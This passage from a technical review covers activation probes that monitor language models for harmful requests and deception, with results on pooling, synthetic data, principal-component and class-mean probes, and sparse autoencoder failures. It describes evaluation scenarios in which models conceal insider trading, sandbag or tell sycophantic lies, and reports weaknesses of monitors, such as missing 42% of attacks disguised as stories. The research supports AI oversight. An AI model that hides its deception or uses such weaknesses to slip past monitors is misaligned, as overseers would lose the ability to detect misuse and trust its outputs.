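| Attacks disguised as stories | 47.6% | 43.4% | 35.5% | 42.5% |
| Short hard negatives | 11.4% | 10.1% | 7.0% | 6.7% |
| Hard negatives over several turns | 8.2% | 3.3% | 4.9% | 11.5% |
| Ordinary very long prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

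Averaging failed on the long prompts because it diluted the harmful request. The ordinary long prompts contained over 900,000 tokens on average, and in a prompt of that length, a harmful request of 100 tokens contributes about one nine-thousandth of the average. Attention pooling has a similar weakness. A token whose product with $q$ is 10 higher than every other token's gets most of the weight in a text of 1,000 tokens, but only about 2.4% among 900,000 others.

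MultiMax avoids dilution by taking the highest token score, but a longer text has more chances to produce a high score by accident. One version with 20 attention heads missed none of the attacks in long prompts and flagged 82% of the ordinary long prompts. The rolling attention probe, which the team selected for further tests, is a compromise. It computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and then takes the highest one:

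$$\text{score} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $a_j$ is its attention weight. Extra tokens in the prompt no longer dilute the signal, and a single odd token usually has less influence than it would if the probe simply took the maximum score.

The two attention columns differ only in whether the training data included long prompts. Adding them cut the misses on long prompts from 88% to 1.3%, but training then required 22 times the resources. The rolling probe came close to this result when trained only on short prompts. It passes each activation through a small neural network, so it has more capacity than the linear probe, which it outperforms. At least in this case, extra capacity of the right form made the probe work better on new text.

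Training on hard negatives reduced the probe's reliance on trigger words but didn't eliminate it. The rolling probe still flagged 6.7% of the short hard negatives, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to do the same task, flagged 14.1%. These false alarms are partly due to the choice of threshold. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as 25 times as bad as one on a hard negative and 10 times as bad as a missed attack, because nearly all real traffic is harmless. They got a lower error rate than with either classifier alone by passing Flash the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain, though the error bars are wide.

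Vulnerability to deliberate attacks remains the largest weakness. The selected probe missed 42% of attacks disguised as stories, and the team reports that its methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. The main results also cover only one kind of misuse and are based on private data.

### When pooling amplifies keywords

Taking the maximum probe score over tokens or short windows makes a brief attack easier to find, but it also lets a few alarming words determine the result. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) blame this for false alarms on harmless discussions of biology and chemistry. They note that these false alarms persisted in earlier work even though the training data included many harmless conversations from these fields. Adding hard negatives may therefore not be enough if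 the pooling rule favours isolated words.

The probe averages the token scores in each window of 16 tokens, then averages the eight highest windows. This is meant to make a high score depend on evidence from several places. A second term penalises variation among the suspicious-looking windows in harmless training conversations. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method caught about 36% more harmful exchanges than a strong baseline whose AUROC was already 0.974. The gains were much smaller on general high-stakes conversations, where the best existing probe sometimes did slightly better.

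Each token can fall into 16 overlapping windows, so one alarming word can still raise all eight of the highest window scores. The variation penalty may therefore explain much of the improvement, since it directly discourages isolated peaks in harmless text. These changes to pooling and the training objective reduced the dense probe's errors without limiting the number of dimensions it uses.

### Variety in synthetic training data

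Companies often train probes on conversations written by language models, because real examples of harm are scarce. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured how much such data a dense probe needs and when variety helps. The probes had to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training data, and the 14 test sets contained 6,462 conversations in total. The main results are for Gemma-3-27B.

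Three of the four test sets for harmful replies pair each prompt with one harmful and one harmless reply, so a probe that detects only the topic would have an AUROC of 0.5. With 590 synthetic examples, the dense probes averaged 0.93 to 0.97 on these three sets. This suggests that a dense probe can learn more than alarming topics, although the harmless replies in one set are template refusals, which are easy to recognise. The fourth set had the lowest average, 0.74, even though topic could have helped there because its replies don't share prompts.

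Checkervarty then divided each concept's data into kinds of conversation, one for each test set, and trained probes on one kind at a time. For every concept, a probe typically made half of its total improvement within 7 to 17 training examples. How well the probes worked on the other kinds of conversation varied by concept.

| Concept | Mixed examples needed for half the improvement | AUROC on other kinds, synthetic data | AUROC on other kinds, real data |
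|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 22 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 22 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Reply follows the instruction | 164 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

This suggests a way to plan a dataset before any real traffic is available. Let $K$ be the number of kinds and $T$ the AUROC on other kinds. Checkervarty estimates how many mixed examples do the work of one example of the right kind as

$$R = 1 + 2(K-1)(1-T)$$

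If every kind transfers perfectly, $T$ and $R$ are both 1. If none transfers, $T$ is 0.5 and $R$ equals $K$, because only one example in $K$ is useful. For instruction-following on real data, with six kinds and a $T$ of 0.59, the formula gives an $R$ of 5.1, close to the measured 4.7. The formula was within a factor of two of the measured value for 12 of the 14 real test sets and 8 of the 13 synthetic ones.

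Adding more training data of a narrow kind can make a probe worse. When Llama-3.3-70B wrote instruction-following examples from a general description of the concept, the probe's average AUROC fell from 0.78 with 80 examples to 0.71 with 590. When the prompt listed the kinds of conversation in the test sets, the average was 0.80 with 80 examples and 0.88 with 590, so most of the benefit of variety appeared once there were enough examples of each kind.

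Real data transferred less well than synthetic data for all three concepts, perhaps because a language model writes different kinds of conversation in a similar style. A developer who measures transfer only on synthetic data may therefore underestimate how much variety a probe needs. The study used separate conversations from the same sources as the tests to choose when to stop training, so its scores are probably somewhat higher than they would be on entirely unfamiliar text. Three concepts are too few to predict which others will need broad data, but anyone can repeat the transfer measurement for a new concept.

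## Deception probes restricted to a few directions

The remedies so far changed the training data, the text that the probe reads or the way it pools tokens. Another remedy is to limit the directions in activation space that a probe may use. A $k$-sparse SAE probe does this by using only $k$ latents. Studies of deception and of harmful prompts have tried two other restrictions, and both sometimes improved results on new text.

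### The deception datasets

A deception probe should flag replies in which a model misleads someone deliberately rather than by mistake. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained an influential one on Llama 3.3 70B in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was trained. Goldowsky-Dill's team inserted a factual statement as the model's own reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. A logistic regression learned to distinguish the two cases using the activations on the statement. The last five tokens were left out, so the probe sees "The blue whale is the..." but not enough of the statement for it to be true or false. Both classes contain the same statements,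 so the probe can't rely on trigger words in the reply to distinguish them.

The test scenarios are very different from these facts. In role-playing, the model plays a character with a reason to lie. In insider trading, it acts as a trader who has used inside information and may hide having done so. In sandbagging, it deliberately does badly on some tasks. The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on test sets such as insider trading and sandbagging.

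Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also trained probes on SAE latents. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) summarises their comparison, reporting that logistic regression on the raw activation best separated deceptive replies from transcripts unrelated to deception. The methods did about equally well at separating deceptive replies from honest ones. The dense probe's main advantage was therefore fewer false alarms on ordinary text, which makes up nearly all of what a monitor reads.

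More recently, *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) trained probes on the raw activations of Gemma 2 27B and on all 131,072 latents of an SAE, and found that the two performed similarly. But logistic regression did no better than guessing on either. Its average AUROC over four test sets was 0.50 on the raw activations and 0.48 on the latents, so we can't conclude much about either representation from this result.

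Probes trained with the Apollo recipe have also performed poorly in other tests. Natarajan and colleagues report that they often flag fiction and role-play as deceptive. On Gemma 2 9B, the original instructions produced a probe with an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten deception datasets, and only 0.518 on sandbagging. They trained 2,000 probes, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the layer explained 2.7%. Probes trained on the test datasets themselves scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations did contain the information a linear probe needs.

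### Principal components

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Daniel Yoo and Adrians Skapars ask whether a probe trained on one kind of deception would work on others if it could use only some directions, in this case principal components (PCs).

One can picture the training activations as a cloud of points. The first PC is the direction in which the cloud is longest, meaning that the activations vary most along it. The second is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on:

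$$v_i = \underset{\|v\|=1,\; v \perp v_1,\dots,v_{i-1}}{\arg\max}\ \operatorname{Var}(v \cdot x)$$

A probe on a set $S$ of components uses only the activation's position along each of them:

$$p(x) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i\,(v_i \cdot x)\Big)$$

Like SAE latents, PCs generally draw on every raw dimension and are found without labels. But computing them doesn't set any values to zero, so a probe on PCs is still a linear probe on $x$, with its weight vector confined to the span of the chosen directions. A dense probe could learn the same rule, so if the restricted probe does better on new text, the restriction must have kept it from learning a worse rule.

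### Which components transfer

Yoo and Skapars used the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and averaged its layer 15 residual stream over the tokens of each reply. They trained their probes only on the role-playing scenarios. GPT-4o labelled the replies, and dropping the ambiguous ones left 172 deceptive and 59 honest examples. A dense probe with 4,096 dimensions can fit almost any labelling of 231 examples, so restricting it to a few directions might well help.

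| Test set | What happens | Honest | Deceptive | Dense probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | The model decides whether to report that it used inside information | 194 | 61 | 0.706 |
| Insider trading, confirmation | The model has hidden this, and someone asks it to confirm that it used none | 38 | 84 | 0.874 |
| Sandbagging | Instructions tell the model to underperform on some tasks only | 375 | 246 | 0.606 |

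The first 100 principal components of the role-playing activations contained enough information to detect deception in the test sets. Probes trained on each test set's own labels, using only these components, reached AUROCs of 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869 on held-out examples. The dense probe had learned a direction that didn't transfer, although the same components contained better ones.

A greedy search started with no components and repeatedly added whichever one most improved the AUROC on the test set, refitting the probe's weights on role-playing data each time. It stopped when no addition improved the AUROC by more than 0.001. On average it chose 15 components for the insider-trading report, 8 for the confirmation and 14 for sandbagging. The AUROC rose to 0.929 on the report and 0.832 on sandbagging, close to the AUROC of probes trained on those datasets.

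However, the search used labels from the target data, and a developer with such labels could simply train on them. Yoo and Skapars scored each selection on examples they hadn't used to make it, so reusing examples didn't inflate the figures. The experiment shows that a small set of components with good transfer exists, but not how to find one for a kind of deception that nobody has labelled yet.

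The obvious rules for finding one all failed on at least one of the harder test sets:

- Taking the same number of components in order of variance matched the greedy search on the confirmation set, but fell far behind it on the other two.
- Taking the components with the largest weights in the role-playing probe did about as well as the dense probe.
- Taking the components with the largest weights in a probe trained on the target data worked on the report, but on sandbagging the AUROC was below 0.5.

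The last failure is odd because this rule also uses target labels. It probably occurs because some components relate to deception in opposite ways in the two datasets. Suppose a component is high for deceptive role-playing replies and low for deceptive sandbagging replies. It separates the classes in both datasets, so the rule selects it, but a probe fitted to role-playing data gives it the wrong sign for sandbagging. The greedy search avoids such components because it tests each one with weights fitted to the role-playing data.

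The failure of the second rule matters most for sparse probes, because most selection methods rank features by their usefulness on the training data. The dense probe's 15 most heavily used components included ten of the twelve with the highest variance. The greedy search chose two of those twelve for the report, one for sandbagging, and none for the confirmation.

L2 regularisation may be partly responsible. A component with a tenth of another's standard deviation needs ten times the weight to move the score equally far, which increases the penalty a hundredfold. A regularised probe therefore relies more on high-variance components even if low-variance ones are just as informative. This fits Bombari and Mondelli's result that a penalty shifts weight onto spurious features that vary strongly along a few directions. (The ranking multiplies each weight by the component's standard deviation,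 which also favours high variance.) *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), whose analysis guided the choice of layer 15, found that true and false statements overlap in the highest-variance directions of Llama 3.3 70B and that the information about truth was in directions with less variance.

The dense probe plausibly learned stylistic cues from its training data. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on narrow pairs of honest and deceptive text seem to rely on hedging, shorter replies and changes of register.

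### Choosing components by description

Yoo and Skapars also tried to select components without any target data. For each of the 100 PCs, they collected the eight role-playing examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. GPT-5-mini described how the two groups differed and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the direction would be for detecting deception in other settings. They instructed it to give low scores to directions that reflected surface cues, habits of wording or phrasing specific to the task.

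No component scored above 6. Nineteen scored 6 in both of two runs, and the researchers trained a probe on those.

| Directions available to the probe | Labels used | Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (dense probe) | Role-playing | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 PCs chosen by description | Role-playing | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| About 15 PCs chosen by greedy search | Role-playing, and target labels for selection | 0.929 | 0.832 |
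| First 100 PCs | Target | 0.936 | 0.869 |

Selecting components by description closed 78% of the gap between the dense probe and the greedy search on the report and 25% of it on sandbagging. On the confirmation set, nearly every method did about equally well. On the two harder sets, the first 19 components by variance and the 81 components that the model had rejected both did much worse than the ones selected by description. Restricting the probe to a few directions made it transfer only if they were the right ones, and its weights on the training data didn't reveal which those were.

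Some of the descriptions make the choice look sensible. GPT-5-mini gave a 6 to a component that contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details, and the greedy search had picked that component for both the report and sandbagging. The component with the largest weight in the dense probe also contrasted denial with admission, but it got a 3 because it seemed to depend on cues such as an explicit "No". However, the ratings are unreliable. Another component that contrasted denying with admitting got a 6, even though it also relied on explicit "Yes" and "No" answers. One that the greedy search chose for two test sets got a 3 because it seemed to be about medical leave and project updates.

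Kantamneni and colleagues had gained much less from pruning SAE latents by description, but some of their latents had stopped firing on the new text, and no selection could fix that. Here the 100 PCs contained directions that worked on the new data, so a good selection could find them.

The evidence is still limited because it comes from a workshop paper with one model, one layer and one small training set. The AUROC on sandbagging improved by 0.056, and by a rough calculation each of the two AUROCs has a standard error of about 0.02. Yoo and Skapars report no comparison with random sets of 19 components. Since the dense probe relied heavily on high-variance components, a random set that mostly left those out might also have improved transfer. They also did not change the components inside the model to check whether their effects match their descriptions.

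Training on more kinds of deception is a less delicate way to find general directions. Ying and colleagues trained dense probes on five kinds of truth, including empirical facts, logic and fiction. Probes trained on one kind usually worked on the others, but they had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. When they trained a single probe on all the datasets together, the first direction they extracted was between 85% and 100% accurate, depending on the dataset. The joint training set included sycophantic lies, so this result doesn't test the probe on an unfamiliar kind of deception. Ying and colleagues warn that a broadly trained probe may still miss new kinds.

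### The class-mean direction

A class-mean probe restricts the weights in a different way. It is dense, but training doesn't search for its direction. It uses the line from the average negative example to the average positive one:

$$w = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}, \qquad \text{score}(x) = w \cdot x$$

Here $\mu^{+}$ and $\mu^{-}$ are the mean activations of the two classes. Almost every weight is non-zero, so this probe is as dense as logistic regression, but it has much less freedom because the two means determine all of its weights. A few unusual training examples can change the direction that logistic regression finds, but they barely change the means.

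A class-mean probe also ignores how much the activations vary. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best linear direction is

$$w^{*} = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu^{+} - \mu^{-})$$

and logistic regression converges to it with enough data. The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ boosts directions in which the activations hardly vary, so a tiny but consistent difference between the classes can get a very large weight.

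Suppose two independent directions separate the classes equally well. Along the wide one, the class means are 2 apart and the standard deviation within each class is 1. Along the narrow one, both numbers are 20 times smaller. Logistic regression uses the two equally and has an AUROC of 0.98, while the class-mean probe uses almost only the wide direction and has an AUROC of 0.92. If either direction is a shortcut that reverses on new text, logistic regression falls to 0.50. The class-mean probe stays at 0.92 if the narrow direction reverses, but falls to 0.08 if the wide one does.

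The class-mean probe thus makes an assumption too, that the true signal lies where the activations vary a lot. It does not protect against shortcuts that have the same variance as everything else. In the earlier constructed example, which has such shortcuts, the class-mean probe has the same direction as the best dense probe and fails in the same way.

In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) compared the two methods on harmful prompts, using seven safety benchmarks and nine chat models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters. At each layer, they scored the last token of the prompt either along the class-mean direction or with a fitted logistic regression. In both cases, a second logistic regression combined the scores from all layers, so even the class-mean version has one fitted weight per layer.

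On new prompts from the benchmarks used in training, the class-mean version had an average AUROC of 0.911 and the fitted version 0.954. When Sim and Park held out one benchmark at a time, much as Fomin did with datasets, the difference disappeared.

| Held-out benchmark | Class-mean directions | Fitted directions |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.877 | 0.799 |
| JBB-Behaviors | 0.937 | 0.871 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.906 | 0.900 |
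| XSTest | 0.979 | 0.990 |
| BeaverTails | 0.733 | 0.767 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.920 | 0.965 |
| DoNotAnswer | 0.868 | 0.933 |
| Average | 0.889 | 0.889 |

The two versions have equal averages, but their scores on individual benchmarks differ by up to 0.08 in both directions, and the fitted version was ahead on four of the seven. Choosing class means would therefore have helped or hurt depending on which kind of prompt came next.

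Sim and Park also measured how far apart the classes were at each layer, dividing the gap between their average scores by the spread of the scores. On the three benchmarks they consider hardest (ToxicChat, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF), the fitted directions kept only 31% of their training separation when the benchmarks were held out, while the class-mean directions kept 92%. The class means' advantage is smaller than these percentages suggest. If the scores were normally distributed, the AUROC would fall from roughly 0.997 in training to 0.80 on the held-out benchmarks for the fitted directions, and from roughly 0.86 to 0.83 for the class means. The class-mean directions lost less mainly because they had separated the training data less sharply.

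Class means have done less well on deception. Logistic regression beat them, along with other methods, in Apollo's comparison with unrelated transcripts, and Moustafa and colleagues found them generally the weakest of their structured probes. On a test set in which a model tries to convince the user of something false about itself, logistic regression on the deeper layer of Mistral Small 3.1 had an AUROC of 0.84, while class means had 0.44. These results would be expected if information about truth and deception lies in low-variance directions, as Ying and colleagues found for truth.

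Bajwa and Poesio trained probes for three behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B and found that no type of probe was best on every test. A class-mean probe was best on a set of deceptive replies similar in form to the training data (0.992) and on sycophantic answers to arithmetic questions (0.879). Logistic regression was best on role-playing (0.706) and on recognising high-stakes conversations (0.774). They chose the layer based on how well a class-mean probe did there, which slightly favours class means. They also didn't test the sycophancy probes separately on cases where the user was right, so those probes may have learned to detect agreement with the user instead of sycophancy.

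## Whether sparsity or the learned dictionary is at fault

Sparse SAE probes may fail on new text because a few features can't express the concept, or because the SAE hasn't found the right ones. A better dictionary would help only in the second case. Nobody knows a language model's true features, so three studies from 2026 generate artificial activations from features chosen by the experimenters, then compare those features with the ones an SAE finds.

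In these experiments the concept is always a single true feature, so a probe on one latent would do very well if the SAE were perfect. The experiments can show that SAEs fail even under these favourable conditions, but they can't show that a real model represents harmful intent or deception as a single feature, or even as a combination of a few.

### Probing for known features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is the most realistic of the three test beds. It generates 768-dimensional activations from 16,384 features, with about 34 active at a time. Some features are far more common than others, and some tend to occur together. Most features also form a hierarchy in which a specific feature can be active only when its parent is, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog".

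The study scores each latent as a detector for the true feature whose direction it matches best. Precision $P$ is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, and recall $R$ is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A latent with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.67 has an F1 of 0.73.

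The best SAEs, which used Matryoshka training, reached a mean F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regressions trained on the activations with the true labels had a mean F1 of 0.974 and a mean AUROC of 0.9999. The activations therefore contained almost all the information needed to detect each feature with a linear rule, and the SAEs lost some of that information. The probe's sparsity can't explain the loss, because each concept here is exactly one feature.

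The comparison probably overstates the gap a little. A latent counts as firing whenever its value is positive, while a logistic regression learns its threshold from labels. A $k$-sparse probe would also learn a threshold, so it could ignore a latent's weakest firings. The two averages also cover different features, since the regressions covered the 4,096 most common ones and each latent was scored on whichever feature it matched.

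The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they think SAEs for language models are also always too small. An SAE without room for every feature reduces its reconstruction error by mixing several features into one latent. A probe that selects such a latent also picks up the other features in it, which may be unrelated to the concept.

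### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

An SAE can fail even with exactly as many latents as there are features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, about 20 of them active at a time, and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents. They measured reconstruction by explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations $x$ that the reconstructions $\hat{x}$ reproduce:

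$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\mathbb{E}[x]\|^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always predicting the average activation scores 0.

The table shows the share of true features that each of the four tested designs recovered. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents for every activation, BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and the fourth uses Matryoshka training.

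| Frequencies of the features | Explained variance | TopK | The other three designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | About 0.67 for the other three | 99.9% | Almost none |
| Ranging from very rare to common | About 0.71 | 43% | 7–9% |

When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK learned a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only three of the 3,200 features. TopK's success shows that the problem was solvable, so the other designs failed because of how they learn.

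With unequal frequencies, which are closer to real data, the SAEs found almost only the most common features. This makes the high explained variance less surprising. I calculate roughly from the paper's distribution that the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so an SAE can get a good reconstruction score by representing those well and approximating the rest. This bias is awkward for a safety probe, because requests about topics such as nerve agents are very rare in the text used to train SAEs.

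Korznikov and colleagues also used real activations from Gemma-2-2B to compare fully trained SAEs with versions that had some parts fixed at random values. The version most relevant to probing has a frozen encoder, so each latent responds to a random direction in the activation, and training sets only the threshold and the decoder. The researchers picked the single best latent for each of several concepts, such as a person's profession or the language of a text. The frozen-encoder latents averaged 65% accuracy, compared with 70% for a fully trained SAE at the same sparsity and 50% for guessing. Random directions gave three quarters of the fully trained SAE's improvement over guessing.

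There are 73,728 latents, so some will match almost any label by chance. This may be why in-distribution accuracy predicted transfer so poorly in Heindrich and colleagues' tests.

The paper's main comparison is less convincing. It uses SAEs whose decoder directions can move during training as long as they keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. These SAEs scored 0.69 on the probing task, and fully trained ones scored 0.72. But a direction at that limit has a learned component 0.6 times its length, which is a lot in a space with 2,304 dimensions. The close scores therefore don't show that random features are as good as learned ones.

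### Feature absorption

The hierarchy in SynthSAEBench matters because SAEs exhibit feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept does not activate on cases that a narrower latent covers.

Sparsity encourages a general latent to stay inactive when a more specific one is active. Suppose a model represents "dog" with a unit vector $u$ and "golden retriever" with an orthogonal unit vector $v$. A text about a golden retriever then has the activation $u+v$. An SAE can reconstruct it perfectly with two latents, along $u$ and $v$, or with a single latent along $u+v$. The single latent keeps one fewer latent active and cuts an L1 penalty from 2 to about 1.41, so training favours it. The "dog" latent must then be zero on golden retrievers, since otherwise the reconstruction would contain too much of $u$. An encoder row of $u-v$ does this, because it gives 1 for other dogs and 0 for golden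 retrievers.

A one-latent probe for dogs would miss every golden retriever. Adding the golden-retriever latent fixes that case, but a selection rule will choose it only if the training set contains enough golden retrievers. If the new text is about spaniels and they also have their own latent, the probe fails again. A dense probe that points along $u$ scores every dog the same, because absorption happens in the SAE and leaves the model's activation unchanged.

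A probe on all the latents falls in between, since it can learn a separate weight for each narrow latent that fires in its training data but can't learn one for a latent that never fires there. A latent for harmful requests could fail in the same way if narrower latents covered particular weapons or crimes. That would fit the results in which sparse probes were nearly perfect in-distribution but lost accuracy on new text.

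*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured the problem in the Gemma Scope SAEs, using the first letter of a word as the general concept. It used $k$-sparse probes to find concepts that an SAE had split between latents. For the letter L, the F1 score rose sharply when the probe could use two latents instead of one, while for N it hardly changed. Absorption was more common in SAEs with more latents and in those with fewer latents active at a time.

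This only partly fits the results of Kantamneni and colleagues, whose probes improved with more active latents but hardly changed with dictionary size. The DeepMind team's SAEs must also have had a defect other than absorption, because the team's probes lost accuracy on SAE reconstructions even though absorption leaves the "dog" direction in the reconstruction of a golden retriever.

### Latents that change with the wording

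If the SAE assigns the same request to different latents depending on its wording, a probe trained on one wording may miss another. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how wording changes the latents in 27 published SAEs for eight language models. They changed 1,000 prompts in six ways, for example by adding an irrelevant sentence, putting a label such as "Prompt:" in front, inserting punctuation or swapping a name. They compared the latents at the end of the same phrase each time.

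Added context and labels deactivated 45% to 49% of the latents that were active on the original prompt. Extra punctuation deactivated 19%, and word substitutions 13%. Some of this is expected, because a model's activation on a phrase depends on the text before it. But the request stayed much the same, so a probe for harmful requests should be unaffected by most of these changes.

Mei and Ma trained one probe each for Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B on 1,200 harmful and harmless prompts. An elastic-net penalty, a mixture of L1 and L2, left 415 latents with non-zero weights for Gemma and 862 for Llama. The probes held up better under changes to the prompts than the turnover in latents would suggest. The Gemma probe had an AUROC of 0.941 on the original prompts and at least 0.926 under every change, and the Llama probe had 0.919 and at least 0.906. However, 4.2% to 9.5% of the decisions flipped,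 depending on the model and the change.

A few latents caused most of the errors. For each prompt, the researchers used some of its altered versions to find about 20 latents that kept shifting in the same direction. On other altered versions, resetting only those latents to their original values corrected 72% of the probe's mistakes.

A probe that relies on hundreds of latents can lose several and still rank prompts well. A 16-sparse probe would have fewer left to compensate for any it lost, although it might happen to avoid the unstable ones. Both probes in this experiment use SAE latents, so we can't tell from it whether a dense probe would have flipped fewer decisions.

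### A rule that bends under compression

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), one of the synthetic studies, argues that dense probes have a weakness too, because a linear probe may be unable to read features even when the model represents them linearly. Let $z$ contain the values of the true features and let the activation be $y = Wz$. If there are more features than dimensions, $W$ compresses them, and a rule that is linear in $z$ may no longer be linear in $y$.

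Their smallest example has three features with values between 0 and 1, two of which are active at a time, and a two-dimensional activation. The label is positive when $z_1 > 0.5$. The training data contain the pairs $(z_1,z_2)$ and $(z_2,z_3)$, but $z_1$ and $z_3$ never occur together. Any suitable $W$ illustrates the problem, and a convenient one gives

$$y = (z_1 - z_3,\; z_2 - z_3)$$

| Active pair | Activation | $z_1$ in terms of $y$ | Used for |
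|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1, z_2$ | $(z_1,\; z_2)$ | $y_1$ | Training |
| $z_2, z_3$ | $(-z_3,\; z_2-z_3)$ | 0 | Training |
| $z_1, z_3$ | $(z_1-z_3,\; -z_3)$ | $y_1-y_2$ | Testing |

On the training pairs, the rule $y_1 > 0.5$ makes no mistakes, and with enough data it is the only linear rule that makes none. On the unseen pair, $y_1$ equals $z_1 - z_3$, so the probe subtracts $z_3$ from the feature it should detect. If $z_1 = 0.9$ and $z_3 = 0.6$, the activation is $(0.3, -0.6)$ and the probe wrongly classifies it as negative. If both values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe misses three quarters of the positive cases and is 62.5% accurate.

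Adding the missing pair to the training data wouldn't fully fix this failure. The correct boundary is the vertical line $y_1 = 0.5$ where $y_2$ is positive and the diagonal $y_1 - y_2 = 0.5$ where $y_2$ is negative, so no linear probe can match all of it. The failure therefore differs from an ordinary shortcut, which better data can remove.

Knowing that at most two features are active and that none is negative is enough to find the right answer, because only $z_1 = 0.9$ and $z_3 = 0.6$ can then produce $(0.3, -0.6)$. A one-feature probe on the recovered $z_1$ would then be correct on every pair, including the one absent from training.

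An ordinary SAE encoder can't recover $z_1$ exactly here, even with the right dictionary. Each latent is one linear function of the activation with its low values set to zero, but $z_1$ equals $y_1$ for one pair and $y_1 - y_2$ for another. A probe that thresholds one such latent has a straight boundary, like the dense probe.

How much this matters in a real model depends on how many features and dimensions the model has. For a million features with 100 active at a time, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that about 920 dimensions are enough for a nonlinear method to recover them, while a linear method needs about 20,000. Many language models have a few thousand dimensions, which falls between the two estimates. The estimates come from formulas that ignore constant factors, so they are only rough. The linear formula gives about 2,000 dimensions for SynthSAEBench, yet linear probes worked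 almost perfectly there with 768.

The two tasks differ in ways that could explain this. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ask only whether a feature is present, and a present feature usually has a value well above zero. Telling 0.45 from 0.55 is much harder when other features interfere. They also didn't withhold any combinations of features, whereas the linear probe in the three-feature example fails on withheld combinations.

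### Solving for the code of each example

The alternative to a learned encoder is to solve for the sparse code of each activation separately. Given a dictionary $W$, one looks for the code $h$ that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|y - Wh\|^2 + \lambda\,\|h\|_1$$

The FISTA algorithm does this by starting with all the values at zero. At each step, it adjusts them to reduce the reconstruction error, then shrinks them towards zero. It usually takes 100 to 300 steps, whereas an SAE's encoder needs only one. Because FISTA has no trained parameters apart from the dictionary, it can't learn which features tend to occur together.

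Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this with 50 to 10,000 features, usually with ten active. In training, the feature that determined the label occurred only with features from one half of the list, and in the test only with those from the other half. When FISTA used the true dictionary, a logistic regression on its codes reached about 97% accuracy on the new combinations, regardless of the number of features.

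Without the true dictionary, the result depended on whether the method could learn a good one. With 100 features and at least 1,000 training examples, a classical method that alternates between solving for the codes and updating the dictionary reached 88%. A linear probe reached 68%, and the SAEs did worse than that. With thousands of features, the classical method couldn't find the right directions either and did worse than the linear probe.

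The paper's introduction attributes SAE failures to the encoder, but its experiments suggest the dictionary is the main cause. When the researchers kept an SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA, the codes generally matched the true features about as badly as before. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, both versions scored roughly 0.15 to 0.4, while the classical method scored 0.75 to 0.95. The encoder probably contributes too, since the appendix describes consistent gains from replacing it, especially on new combinations.

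TopK was again an exception on small problems. With 100 features, its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones. With 5,000 features, it activated about the right number of latents, but only 3% of them were correct.

A more powerful way of computing codes doesn't necessarily produce a better dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick latents for each activation one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before picking the next. These had the best reconstruction of any design in SynthSAEBench but poor F1 scores. When they packed the features into fewer dimensions, reconstruction improved further, but the latents matched the true features less well. The flexible encoder seems to have used accidental overlaps between features to reconstruct activations without finding the features themselves.

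Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried their classical method on real activations, using eight text-classification datasets. The numbers are average accuracies.

| Model | Classical method with FISTA | SAE | Dense probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.4% | 92.2% | 92.2% |
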